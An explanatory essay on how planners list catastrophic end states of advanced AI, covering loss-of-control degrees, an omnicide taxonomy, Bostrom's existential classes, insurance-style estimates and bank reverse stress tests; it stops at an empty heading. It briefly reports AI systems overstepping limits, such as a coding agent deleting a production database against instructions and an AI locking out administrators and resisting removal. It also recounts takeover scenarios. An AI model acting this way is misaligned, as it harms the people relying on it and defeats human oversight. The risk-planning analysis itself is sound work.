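# Listing the plausible catastrophic end states of advanced AI and choosing which to plan for

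## What counts as an end state, and why the space of futures is large

Planning for catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding which outcomes a government or company will prepare for. "Advanced" covers general-purpose systems at or beyond the present frontier, meaning models that write software, plan over many steps and operate computers with little supervision. Researchers have described many kinds of disaster that such systems could cause or worsen, including engineered pandemics, power grid failures, wars, and a world in which humans no longer decide anything important. Preparing for each takes staff, money and time, so an organisation can prepare for only a handful.

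Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to closely tracking three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning an AI system's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which areas to include. The list reflects its belief that only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm.

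Researchers who have tried to cover the full range of AI harms are more pessimistic. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which applies methods from nuclear power and aerospace to AI systems, calls it "impossible to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm". *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that risk analysts normally know which events to worry about and struggle to assign them probabilities, but with frontier AI they also lack a full list of events.

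These positions can both be right, because they count different things. The list of dangerous capabilities can be short even if those capabilities could do damage in an enormous number of ways.

### How fast the combinations grow

Suppose a planner reduces the future to six yes/no questions. Does one developer hold a clear lead? Can AI systems do AI research without people? Do the major powers have a working agreement on AI? Can anyone download the strongest models? Do hospitals and power grids depend on AI agents? Can people reliably shut down a system that misbehaves? Each question doubles the number of combinations of answers, so six questions give 64, few enough that a patient team could write a page about each.

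Twenty questions with two possible answers each give 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, combinations. A planner who spent one minute on each combination, day and night, would need about two years. With three possible answers per question, there would be roughly 3.5 billion combinations. These counts don't include the order of events, which can matter a great deal. For example, an agreement signed before a crisis differs from one signed after it. Six events can happen in 720 different orders.

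The figure of a million is too high because some combinations contradict themselves and many others differ only in ways that no planner would care about. Careful pruning can remove this surplus. But the figure also leaves out futures that depend on questions nobody thought to ask. That problem is harder to fix, because no amount of work on the existing twenty questions will reveal the missing ones.

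Wisakanto and colleagues encountered the same growth when they studied how the characteristics of an AI system interact. In their method, assessors examine pairs of characteristics, such as a capability and a body of knowledge. Twenty characteristics make 190 pairs, which are tedious but possible to examine. They also make 1,140 groups of three, and for groups of three or more, assessors instead catalogue threats that people already know or can think up.

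### Many routes, fewer endings

We can hope for a short list of end states because different routes often lead to the same one. Nuclear engineers make heavy use of this fact. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates it in its 2013 glossary of risk-assessment terms with a person who jumps from an airplane carrying a main parachute and a reserve. Each parachute can work or fail, which gives four combinations. But if the main parachute opens, the reserve doesn't matter, so there are only three routes. Two end with the jumper landing safely and one ends with a casualty. Engineers draw this as an event tree, a diagram that starts from one initiating event and branches wherever something can succeed or fail.

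The parachute example works because everyone knows beforehand how a jump can end. People disagree about the possible end states of advanced AI, so we need slightly stricter terms to distinguish them from the routes that lead there.

Suppose an AI agent gains access to computers without authorisation. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools.

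A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is the model's skill at breaking into computers, which exists even if the agent never breaks into anything. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies the cyber-capable model as the hazard, the attack as the event, and damage to critical infrastructure as one possible consequence. The same skill helps defenders find holes in their own systems, so a hazard isn't necessarily something anyone wants to remove.

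A *pathway* is a causal sequence that leads to an end state. In one pathway, an operator gives the agent wide permissions to save time, the agent comes across a password in a stray file, it logs in to a hospital network, and it locks the administrators out. A *scenario* is a described course of events, something to think with and not a forecast. It might tell that same story with a named hospital and a date in March. (Nuclear engineers use "accident scenario" for the pathway itself, which is worth knowing when reading their reports.)

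A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a given harm, by what steps and with what capabilities. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, similarly describes it as a rigorous exploration of particular mechanisms by which AI could lead to catastrophe. Chin prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because a threat model implies an attacker and some AI risks have none. The ordinary word "threat" does suggest an attacker, but in the broader sense used here, the cause can be a faulty agent, or several institutions that have each come to rely on it.

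An *end state*, finally, is a lasting condition of the world in which a process finishes, described without saying how it was reached. The break-in is not an end state, since it sits in the middle of the story, and the story can finish in very different conditions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate three degrees of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems:

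- In what they call Deviation, the harm is small and easy to contain. Staff notice the intruding agent, cancel its passwords and restore the files by evening. A real case they place here is a coding agent that deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- In Bounded loss of control, people regain control at great cost. One scenario they discuss has an AI system lock administrators out of critical systems while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People pull the machines offline, the system resists removal, and recovery is slow, but it comes.
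- In Strict loss of control, the harm is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Nobody is left to regain anything.

All three could start with the same step. They differ in severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the system and to interrupt the damage already under way).

Different causes can also lead to the same end state. A criminal gang with a stolen model, an agent pursuing a badly worded goal and a botched software update could each cause weeks of chaos and many deaths in a country before its networks are restored. A hospital that keeps offline backups and paper procedures is better prepared for all three without having to predict which will happen, and this is the main attraction of planning from end states.

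There is some evidence that outcomes are easier to sort than causes. Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of loss of control in a review of 130 works. They grouped the scenarios they could analyse by outcome because most involved several mechanisms, often cascading, that they could not consistently tell apart. The seven groups were disruption of critical infrastructure, engineered pandemics, large-scale war, cybersecurity incidents, economic disruption, manipulation of people, and extinction.

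The seven groups draw on only 12 of the 40 scenarios, those with an outcome concrete enough for the team to estimate its cost in dollars. Extinction accounts for four of the 12, and the team concedes that it may be over-represented because its cost is so easy to calculate. The team left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for the method. The groups therefore cover the outcomes that authors happened to describe concretely, which may not be the ones most worth fearing.

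A second difficulty is deciding where the "end" is. The NRC defines an end state as a set of conditions "selected" to characterise a plant at the end of a chain of events, and an analyst selects them for a particular job. A Level 1 analysis of a nuclear plant stops at damage to the reactor core. Level 2 starts from that damage and follows it to a failure of the containment building or a release of radioactive material, and Level 3 continues to illness and economic loss. In the case of the AI agent, the security engineer's analysis may stop at a locked network, and the health ministry's may start there. Harm can also develop gradually. Stix and colleagues warn that it may be hard to say when control was lost, and that one degree of loss can slide into another. An end state therefore depends partly on where the analyst chooses to stop, and anyone listing end states should state that choice.

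### "Catastrophic" has no single threshold

Planners also need to decide how bad an outcome must be to go on the list, and they disagree. OpenAI's threshold is "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Chin defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million fatalities or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Chin's death toll is about a thousand times higher than OpenAI's, though it is only an example, while OpenAI's is closer to a working rule.

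Governments have set thresholds too. Stix and colleagues borrow one from a 2011 US assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold was $100 million. A US statute they cite sets a far higher bar for global catastrophic risk. Its definition covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" and gives no number.

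If the AI agent shut down hospital systems and 5,000 people died, that would be severe harm by OpenAI's definition, but the death toll would be far lower than in Chin's example. Two careful people could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

An *existential* outcome permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's future potential. The test is whether humanity can recover, and the death toll settles that only in the case of extinction. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that allow eventual recovery, so its two categories don't overlap. Adding up entries from lists that use these different definitions will therefore produce a wrong count.

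An outcome can be existential without causing deaths or economic damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three existential endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment) and notes that permanent disempowerment could coexist with survival and material prosperity. If humanity were permanently disempowered but nobody died on the way and the economy grew throughout, the outcome would not meet either half of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is measured in deaths and dollars. OpenAI has not ignored the problem, since it tracks self-improvement partly out of concern for human control of AI.

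### Three claims that need separate tests

Arguments about lists of AI catastrophes tend to conflate three claims. The first is that people can describe end states, the conditions in which things might finish, clearly enough to recognise them. The second is that the list can be complete, so that every possible case falls under at least one entry. The third is that planners do better with the list than without it.

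A complete list of end states isn't necessarily useful, and a useful one may be incomplete. "Humans keep control of AI, or they do not" covers every case but tells a planner almost nothing, while a hospital's list of three emergencies may be full of gaps and still save lives. Adding an entry for "none of the above", the *residual category*, makes any list complete, but it matters how likely that entry is. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak names several families of bad outcome, such as catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power in a few hands. He then adds a catch-all he calls a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single cause stands out, and guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be in this way. This is one person's guess, but if he is right, the more specific outcomes on his list are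 together less likely than the catch-all. He also points out that guarding against one outcome can make another more likely. Restricting the strongest models to a few trusted parties, for example, may hinder terrorists but help a would-be autocrat. A planner who works through a list one entry at a time can therefore go wrong even if the list is accurate.

Different evidence bears on each claim. Published lists, expert surveys and scenario exercises help establish whether end states can be named, since they show whether people with different starting points arrive at the same outcomes. Whether a list is complete is partly a matter of logic, but it can also be tested by giving the same system to teams that use different methods of finding hazards and seeing what each one misses, or by comparing old lists with what later happened. Usefulness is the hardest to establish. Some evidence comes from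 banking, which has a long record of failures and a practice of assuming that a bank has failed and working back to the cause. Psychologists have also run experiments on people who imagine that their plan has already gone wrong. The rules AI developers and governments use to choose which outcomes to plan for are weaker evidence, since they show what planners find workable but not whether anyone is safer as a result.

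## Conceptual arguments about whether a list can be complete

Any yes/no question gives a complete list with two entries. For example, either humans keep control of AI or they do not. The strongest arguments that a list of AI catastrophes can be complete use the same method with more informative questions.

### Sorting by who meant to kill

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, apply the method to omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher and Jacob Tsimerman a mathematician, and they wrote for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask how. They start with whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. If someone did, they sort it by who held the intention. This gives five categories, each with a story:

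- **Nobody.** Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the workforce and the electorate. Solar panels earn more than crops, farming stops, and most people starve.
- **States.** Rival countries program drone fleets to retaliate whenever the other side crosses a red line. Each counterattack crosses another line, until the war has killed almost everyone.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies end up fighting their own governments. One releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff and as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails.
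- **Individuals.** Small groups who want humanity dead rehearse their attacks in realistic simulations until the plan works.
- **AI.** An AI system that runs a social media service bribes an employee to steal the code of a more general system, and the two take over. Once their economy no longer needs people, they harvest the survivors as raw material.

The claim of completeness depends on the questions used to sort cases, so it would hold even if every story were implausible. The question "Did anyone intend to kill?" has only two answers. Intentional cases can also be divided by yes/no questions, asking first whether a state intended the killing, then whether another institution did, and then whether individuals did. If every answer is no, the intention must have belonged to an AI system, since nothing else in an AI-driven omnicide could hold one. Critch and Tsimerman place each case in the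 first category that fits, so a plot by a state and a terrorist group counts once, under states.

A planner could be sure that this list is complete without knowing anything about AI. But its first category, "unintentional", is effectively a residual category. It means only that nobody meant to kill, so it includes the starving farm regions, an organism that escapes from a laboratory, Barak's "hot mess", and every accident that nobody has thought of.

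Some cases are also hard to place, so two people may put the same case in different categories even when the list is exhaustive. Critch and Tsimerman count a war as intentional even if the commanders meant to kill only the enemy. They borrow this from the legal doctrine of transferred intent, which treats bystanders who die in a murder as murder victims too. In the case of the machines that harvest people for materials, a reader could call the deaths a side effect of manufacturing and move the case to the first category.

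The list is complete only for omnicide. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to avert. They also leave out every outcome that large numbers of people survive. The list has no entry for a war that killed four billion people and left the rest alive, or for a comfortable world run by machines that people could never again overrule.

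### Outcomes that people survive

Sienicki and Sienicki sort outcomes by what humanity loses, which brings both falling birth rates and the comfortable world back in. They define their three endpoints as follows:

- **Extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A sterile last generation doesn't yet qualify, because technology might still intervene.
- **Irreversible collapse:** humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may live on. Rebuilding need not reproduce today's institutions.
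- **Permanent disempowerment:** humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic means of regaining it.

They don't claim that these endpoints, together with recoverable disasters, cover everything. The endpoints can overlap, since the survivors of a collapse might also have no influence over the machines around them. They also don't specify how influence has to be spread among people. If one dictator commanded every AI system on Earth, a human would still be in charge, and whether humanity had lost its influence would depend on the definition.

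"Permanent" is also difficult to apply, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years might recover in the sixtieth. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for an explanation of why recovery would stay impossible, and don't accept a long delay as proof. Short of extinction, a planner can't conclude that a society has reached an end state just because it is ruined or disempowered.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) tried to sort such outcomes into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot. In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a *crunch*, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings. In a *shriek*, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses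 the things we value.

Bostrom listed possible causes within each of the four classes and added a catch-all, "something unforeseen", to each list. He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life, and the catch-all came seventh out of eleven, ahead of natural disease and asteroid impacts. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, but authors rarely rank unforeseen causes among the known ones instead of leaving them at the end of the list.

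A later version drops the catch-alls. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, builds the classes around technological maturity, by which he means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. If humanity never reaches maturity, it either dies out (*human extinction*) or lives on below that level (*permanent stagnation*). If it does reach maturity, the result may be dismally and irremediably flawed (*flawed realisation*). If the result is not flawed in this way, later events may still permanently ruin humanity's prospects (*subsequent ruination*). A future that escapes all four classes is, by his definition, not an existential catastrophe.

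This scheme has no logical gaps, but it relies on a judgement about value. Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are descriptive classes, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on what makes a future good. He imagines a reliable genie who grants humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a future with a terrible flaw they failed to see. A list of bad outcomes can therefore omit a future that people have described in full, because nobody recognises it as bad.

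A high threshold also excludes many disasters. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk as unnecessarily strict because it excludes disasters that cause mass suffering without extinction. The definition does include permanent damage to humanity's potential. But Bostrom classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, whereas a defence ministry would presumably want both on its list.

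One event can also appear under different headings. Suppose an AI system deliberately kills everyone, then builds a rich civilisation of machines with no conscious experience. Critch and Tsimerman would call this intentional omnicide by AI, and Sienicki and Sienicki would call it extinction. In 2013 Bostrom used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and he gave a takeover by unconscious machines as an example of flawed realisation. All three lists cover the event, so anyone who merged them would count it three times.

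### Do many routes end in few lasting states?

If the world tends to settle into a few lasting conditions, there is a reason beyond convenience to keep lists of end states short. Bostrom gives an argument that it does in the 2013 paper. Human technology is now somewhere between the minimum needed for survival and full maturity, and he doubts that a civilisation could stay in that range forever.

For civilisation to collapse and recover endlessly, the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down global civilisation but too weak to kill off the species. It would also have to strike again after every recovery, even though circumstances would differ and each new civilisation would try to learn from the last. The pattern becomes less likely to hold as the number of cycles grows, so civilisation should eventually either reach maturity or collapse permanently, perhaps to extinction.

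An invented example shows how much this helps. If civilisation has a 1% chance of leaving the band in each century, the chance that it is still inside is about 37% after 100 centuries and below 1% after 500, so it almost certainly leaves eventually. But after one century the chance is still 99%, and few governments plan even that far ahead. Bostrom was thinking on a much longer scale, and calls a delay of several million years "brief". A planner with a twenty-year horizon has to deal with conditions that Bostrom would count as temporary but that last a human lifetime.

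The argument also fails if the chance of leaving shrinks quickly enough. If it is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the chance that civilisation ever leaves is only about 2%. A regime that kept getting better at protecting itself could produce this pattern. Bostrom took the possibility seriously in both papers, and in 2002 he suggested that advanced surveillance might secure a world government against revolt. Such a government would be a lasting state in the middle of the band.

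Even where convergence holds, it narrows the level of technology and leaves most other features of the future open. Technologically mature futures include both the best that Bostrom can imagine and dismally flawed ones. Part of the apparent convergence also comes from the labels. "Permanent disempowerment" covers both a world where machines keep people as contented pets and one where machines keep them in misery, and few people would be indifferent between the two. The fact that many routes lead to the same entry on a list is therefore weak evidence that they lead to the same world.

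### What a broad class tells a planner

A planner may object that none of this helps, because "permanent disempowerment" doesn't identify anyone to watch or anything to switch off. Critch and Tsimerman accept that each of their categories calls for different preventive measures, and they leave those measures out of their paper. Threats within a single category can also call for different measures. The loss of farmland and the escape of an organism could both kill people unintentionally, but protecting farmland would do nothing about the organism.

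A complete list may need a class that is of little use for planning. Bostrom includes subsequent ruination for completeness and because it is needed to estimate what is at stake. But he says we need not worry about it, because the only way to affect it now is to reach maturity in good condition, which means avoiding his other three classes.

The objection is fair for prevention but weaker for recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the probability that humanity still avoids all three endpoints if one happens. Seed stores and printed manuals, like a hospital's offline backups, could improve the second probability whatever caused the catastrophe. People preparing for recovery need to know roughly what condition they might have to recover from, and a broad class is enough for that. Recovery planning works badly for disempowerment, which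 may happen gradually without any catastrophe, so that nobody ever gets the signal to start the plan.

Broad classes can also show which outcomes have been neglected. When Bostrom published the 2013 scheme, he observed that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction. A planner could use the omnicide tree similarly, to check whether existing plans all assume that someone intends the harm. Threatening retaliation might restrain a state, but it would not prevent an unintended collapse of the food system. The planner would still need particular pathways to fill any gap found this way.

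### Events that nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors, starts from particular events. The team wants to estimate losses from AI catastrophes much as an insurer would, even though the list of events is incomplete.

The team compares AI with medicine. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The team uses "radical uncertainty", a term from John Kay and Mervyn King, for frontier AI events that are missing from the list.

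An event missing from the list can also cause problems for the probabilities of the others. In the standard theory, an analyst can add the probabilities of events only after describing them precisely enough to be sure that they don't overlap. *Dark Speculation* concludes that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can describe the set of events. It acknowledges in a footnote that some probability theorists, such as de Finetti, don't share the formulation behind this argument.

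A simpler reply is that an analyst can define one event, such as "AI kills at least a million people before 2040", and give it a probability of 3%, with 97% for its negation. This is mathematically valid, and the probability applies to a defined event. But an analyst who can't say what might happen has little reason to prefer 3% to 0.3% or 30%.

To show what a better procedure would add, the team starts with a standard formula from insurance:

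X(t) = Z1 + Z2 + … + ZN(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random with a constant average rate. If one comes every 20 years on average and costs $200 billion on average, the expected loss over a decade is half that, or $100 billion. The calculation is simple once the inputs are known, but to estimate Z, the analyst needs to know what kind of thing could go wrong.

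*Dark Speculation* divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those that "God alone knows". Events can leave this last group but not return to it. Each group has its own loss process, and the total risk is the sum of the three.

The proposed procedure moves events into the imagined group one at a time, borrowing from an exercise that US insurers carry out for terrorism. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The estimator multiplies the rate of observed events by their average loss, does the same for imagined events, and adds the two results.

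The baseline analyst works from observed events and includes an imagined one only with probability π. For each imagined type of event, this analyst's estimate falls short by (1 − π) × rate × average loss. Suppose the storytellers imagine an event that would happen once in 50 years and cost $500 billion, which is $10 billion a year. If π is 0.2, the baseline analyst counts $2 billion of this and misses $8 billion. An analyst who uses only the historical record has a π of zero and misses the full $10 billion.

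This result is nearly true by definition. The "bias" is measured from the speculating analyst's estimate, which could itself be wrong. If the true figure in the example were $1 billion a year, the baseline analyst would be off by $1 billion and the speculating analyst by $9 billion. The team avoids this problem in its model by assuming that the underwriters' errors in judging losses average out to zero. It admits that estimates for a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't be checked against reality. It also considers the possibility that very anxious underwriters' estimates could lead a regulator to ban something harmless, and hopes that keeping storytellers and underwriters apart will encourage scepticism. The paper has no trial results, and the team says that the best test would be to run the process and see whether it is useful.

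Several other assumptions limit what the model can contribute to a list of end states. It assumes that average losses are finite, so it can't be used by anyone who counts extinction as an infinite loss. It also assumes that catastrophes occur independently, although the team expects real attacks to cluster after someone discovers a new exploit. Finally, the procedure excludes slow-moving risks by design and counts only sudden jumps. If people lost control over the economy through thousands of small, sensible decisions to delegate, the estimate would not include that loss.

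The estimate also leaves out events that nobody has imagined. The model treats them as a given quantity that speculation can reduce but nobody can measure. *Dark Speculation* adds that an AI system working against people might choose harms they have not yet imagined and prepared for. Publishing every story would then help the system avoid the prepared defences, so the team suggests keeping some stories private.

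### The size of the residual

We can write the problem of the missing events as a sum. Let L1 to Ln be the listed classes of catastrophe, and let R be the residual, a catastrophe that fits none of them. Then, over some fixed period:

P(catastrophe) = P(L1) + P(L2) + … + P(Ln) + P(R)

The formula holds only if the classes are disjoint, meaning that no case falls into two of them. If collapse has a probability of 2%, disempowerment 5%, and both together 1%, the chance of at least one is 6%, not the 7% obtained by adding the first two figures. The first-match rule in the omnicide tree removes this double counting.

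Suppose a list has three disjoint classes with probabilities of 4%, 3% and 1%. The total is 8% plus P(R), and from the arithmetic alone, we know only that P(R) is between zero and 92%. A research group then spends a year dividing the 4% class into ten pathways. The ten probabilities add up to 4%, so the total doesn't change. If the group finds that 4% was too high and lowers it to 2.5%, the total becomes 6.5% plus P(R). The group has learned nothing about P(R) from either step, and could continue this work for decades without learning anything about it.

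The work may still change how people feel about P(R). *Dark Speculation* warns that analysts who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what remains, while those who don't may naively assume it is very large.

Unlike refining an old entry, thinking of a new kind of catastrophe moves probability from the residual to the list. If the new entry has a probability of 1%, the listed total rises from 8% to 9%, P(R) falls by one percentage point, and the overall risk stays the same. But since nobody knew what P(R) was before, nobody knows whether the discovery emptied the residual or barely reduced it.

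To measure the residual, an analyst needs information from outside the list. The analyst could estimate the total risk by some other means and subtract the listed part. For example, if the total were 12% and the listed part 8%, the residual would be 4%. In 2002 Bostrom called adding up failure modes the direct method and contrasted it with indirect methods, which start from general facts about the world. One such fact is that we see no sign of alien civilisations, which might be because civilisations tend to destroy themselves at about our stage. This reasoning doesn't give a precise total risk. Bostrom notes that the silence could equally be due to some improbable step in our evolutionary past, in which case it is little evidence about our future. The analyst could also look at how much earlier lists missed, which requires historical evidence.

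Existential outcomes have a residual that is easy to overlook. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of reaching at least one of their endpoints, E, in two parts:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding every endpoint if C happens. If C has a 10% chance of happening and Q is 90%, the chance of reaching an endpoint through C is 1%. The rest of the total chance of reaching an endpoint comes from endpoints that arrive without such a catastrophe, as gradual disempowerment might. A planner who studies only sudden disasters treats this remainder as zero, probably without noticing.

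The probability estimate for a listed risk can be wrong. Bostrom considers an analysis that puts the chance of some disaster close to zero. Suppose the estimate is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of the disaster if it does. The overall probability is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. A long list of carefully estimated small risks can therefore understate the danger even if it omits nothing.

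### Classes are listable, events are not

One side says its list is exhaustive, and the other says nobody can list what might happen. Both are right, because the first claim is about classes of outcome and the second is about particular events. For example, if an organism that nobody had imagined escaped from an AI-run laboratory and killed everyone, that outcome would belong in the unintentional category of the omnicide tree, but no underwriter's catalogue would have included it.

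For omnicide sorted in this way, the residual at the level of classes is exactly zero. Redrawing the boundaries removes the label "none of the above" without reducing our ignorance of the events, because routes that nobody has described now fall inside the classes. The probability of unintentional omnicide is the probability of reaching it by routes that someone has described, plus the probability of reaching it by routes that nobody has. Studying the described routes doesn't measure the second probability, just as refining L1 didn't measure R.

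How much an incomplete list matters depends on where a safeguard acts. Preparations for recovery can still work when the list of events has large gaps. Screening orders for dangerous DNA guards only one route and gives no protection against routes missing from the list. People can't, by definition, recover from permanent disempowerment, so planners have to find the routes to it beforehand, and some of these may be too gradual for a procedure designed to find sudden losses.

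## Bank failures and tests that start from insolvency

Bank supervisors can't list everything that might ruin a bank, but they know that a ruined bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. Unlike most end states, insolvency can be defined by subtracting what the bank owes from what it owns.

A bank owns loans, bonds and cash, and it owes money to depositors and other lenders. The difference between what it owns and what it owes is its capital, which absorbs losses. Fraud, a war, a housing crash or a rise in interest rates can use up the capital, and a supervisor can see that it is gone without knowing the cause. Banks publish accounts, so outsiders can estimate how much capital is left.

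*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) defines a bank as insolvent when the expected value of its assets is too low to pay off all its debts. A loan's value depends on how much the borrower will eventually repay, which the bank has to estimate. If the estimate is too high, the bank can be insolvent while its accounts still show plenty of capital. It can stay open in that condition for some time, until it runs out of cash or a supervisor closes it.

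Running out of cash is a different kind of failure, called a liquidity failure. Suppose a bank has $60 billion in mortgages, $30 billion in business loans and $10 billion in cash, and owes $92 billion. Its capital is therefore $8 billion. If depositors ask for $20 billion in one afternoon, the bank can't pay them all, although it is solvent. It needs another $10 billion in cash and may have to sell loans in a hurry. If buyers offer half of what the loans are worth, the bank must sell $20 billion of loans to raise $10 billion. It loses $10 billion on the sale, which is more than its capital, so the liquidity failure has made it insolvent.

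In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described how a run like this could ruin a healthy bank. If depositors expect others to withdraw, each has reason to withdraw first, and together they cause the run they feared. Such a run could happen almost at random. If most bank failures began this way, watching a bank's capital would give little warning of them.

### One failure out of infinitely many

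Suppose the invented bank loses a fraction x of its mortgages and a fraction y of its business loans. It reaches insolvency when

60x + 30y = 8

Infinitely many pairs of loss rates satisfy this equation, and a planner can't prepare a separate response to each. To choose between them, the planner needs to know how unusual each pair would be. Assume that the two loss rates vary independently around zero, following a bell curve, with standard deviations of 2% for mortgages and 5% for business loans. (A standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average. Real loan losses don't follow a bell curve centred on zero, so this is a simplification.)

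Dividing each loss rate by its standard deviation puts both on the same scale. The distance of any pair of loss rates from normal conditions is then √((x/2%)² + (y/5%)²). Among the pairs that would make the bank fail, the planner looks for the one with the smallest distance.

| Mortgage losses | Business loan losses | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.7% | 5.3 |
| 5% | 16.7% | 4.2 |
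| 5.2% | 16.3% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| 13.3% | 0% | 6.7 |

The nearest failing point is at mortgage losses of about 5.2% and business losses of about 16.3%. One standard deviation of mortgage losses costs the bank 1.2, and one of business losses costs 1.5, so the shortest distance is 8 divided by √(1.2² + 1.5²), or roughly 4.2 standard deviations. Under these assumptions, losses near this point are about 110 times as likely as losses near 10% and 6.7%, although the bank would fail in both cases. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, describe reverse stress testing as a search for the most likely scenarios in which losses exceed a given threshold.

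The planner can now write a story about a slump that hits businesses hard and homeowners less hard. But the choice of story depends on the assumed standard deviations. If mortgage losses varied twice as much, the nearest failing point would move to about 9.6% and 7.5%, and the story would be about a housing crash.

The probability is even more sensitive. If the two kinds of loss are independent, the chance of insolvency is about one in 64,000. If they tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5, it is about one in 3,100, roughly twenty times higher. Yet the nearest failing point barely moves, to 5.7% and 15.3%. A planner can therefore choose a sensible scenario and still be badly wrong about how likely it is.

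### How banks work backwards

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor describes a recession and each bank calculates how much capital it would lose. A reverse stress test starts from the loss. Adams-Kane (2024), in *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing*, describes how the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, the country's central bank, ran one:

1. The supervisor fixes the outcome, such as capital below the legal minimum.
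2. Each bank looks for a plausible set of events that would cause this outcome, given its own business.
3. The bank models what those events would do to its loans, income and capital.
4. If the modelled loss is too small or too large, the bank changes the severity of the events and runs the model again, until the result is close to the target.

The banks in New Zealand then also had to say how they would rebuild their capital. A pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed, starts from failure too, but the team doesn't have to check its story against a model.

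According to a news report, Good Returns' *Banks asses what stressors could destroy capital buffers* (2024), 13 banks took part. Most included a geopolitical event in their scenarios, and others chose an earthquake, a volcanic eruption near Auckland, foot-and-mouth disease or another pandemic. Several banks thought a combination of events was the most likely way to breach the minimum. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Geopolitical tensions highlighted as risk to financial stability* (2024) adds that many scenarios came with secondary shocks, such as a cyberattack or insurers withdrawing cover.

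Different disasters reduced the banks' capital in similar ways. Adams-Kane found that a handful of factors drove the large credit losses, above all unemployment and property prices. An eruption or a trade war, for example, can leave people unable to repay a mortgage on a house that has lost value. A supervisor who watches unemployment and property prices therefore has some protection against disasters that no bank thought of.

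Some of this convergence may come from how the models are built, since a model that calculates loan losses from unemployment will produce results in which unemployment matters. Disasters that ruin a bank in other ways, such as by destroying its records, would be harder to identify with such a model.

The banks also differed on how bad conditions would have to get for them to fail. Good Returns reports that unemployment in their scenarios ranged from 8% to 18%, and the fall in output from 3% to 24%. It points out that New Zealand's unemployment reached 11.2% in 1991, so 8% doesn't look extreme. The bank that chose 8% may be fragile, or it may have combined mild unemployment with other severe shocks. Outsiders can't tell which, because the central bank didn't name the banks.

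The next year's ordinary stress test also used geopolitical shocks (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2025). The public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reports that one scenario combined a deep recession with a 35% fall in house prices, and a separate one modelled a severe run on deposits. Testing for both makes sense because a bank with enough capital to survive the recession could still run out of cash if depositors withdrew their money.

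### The European test of 2026

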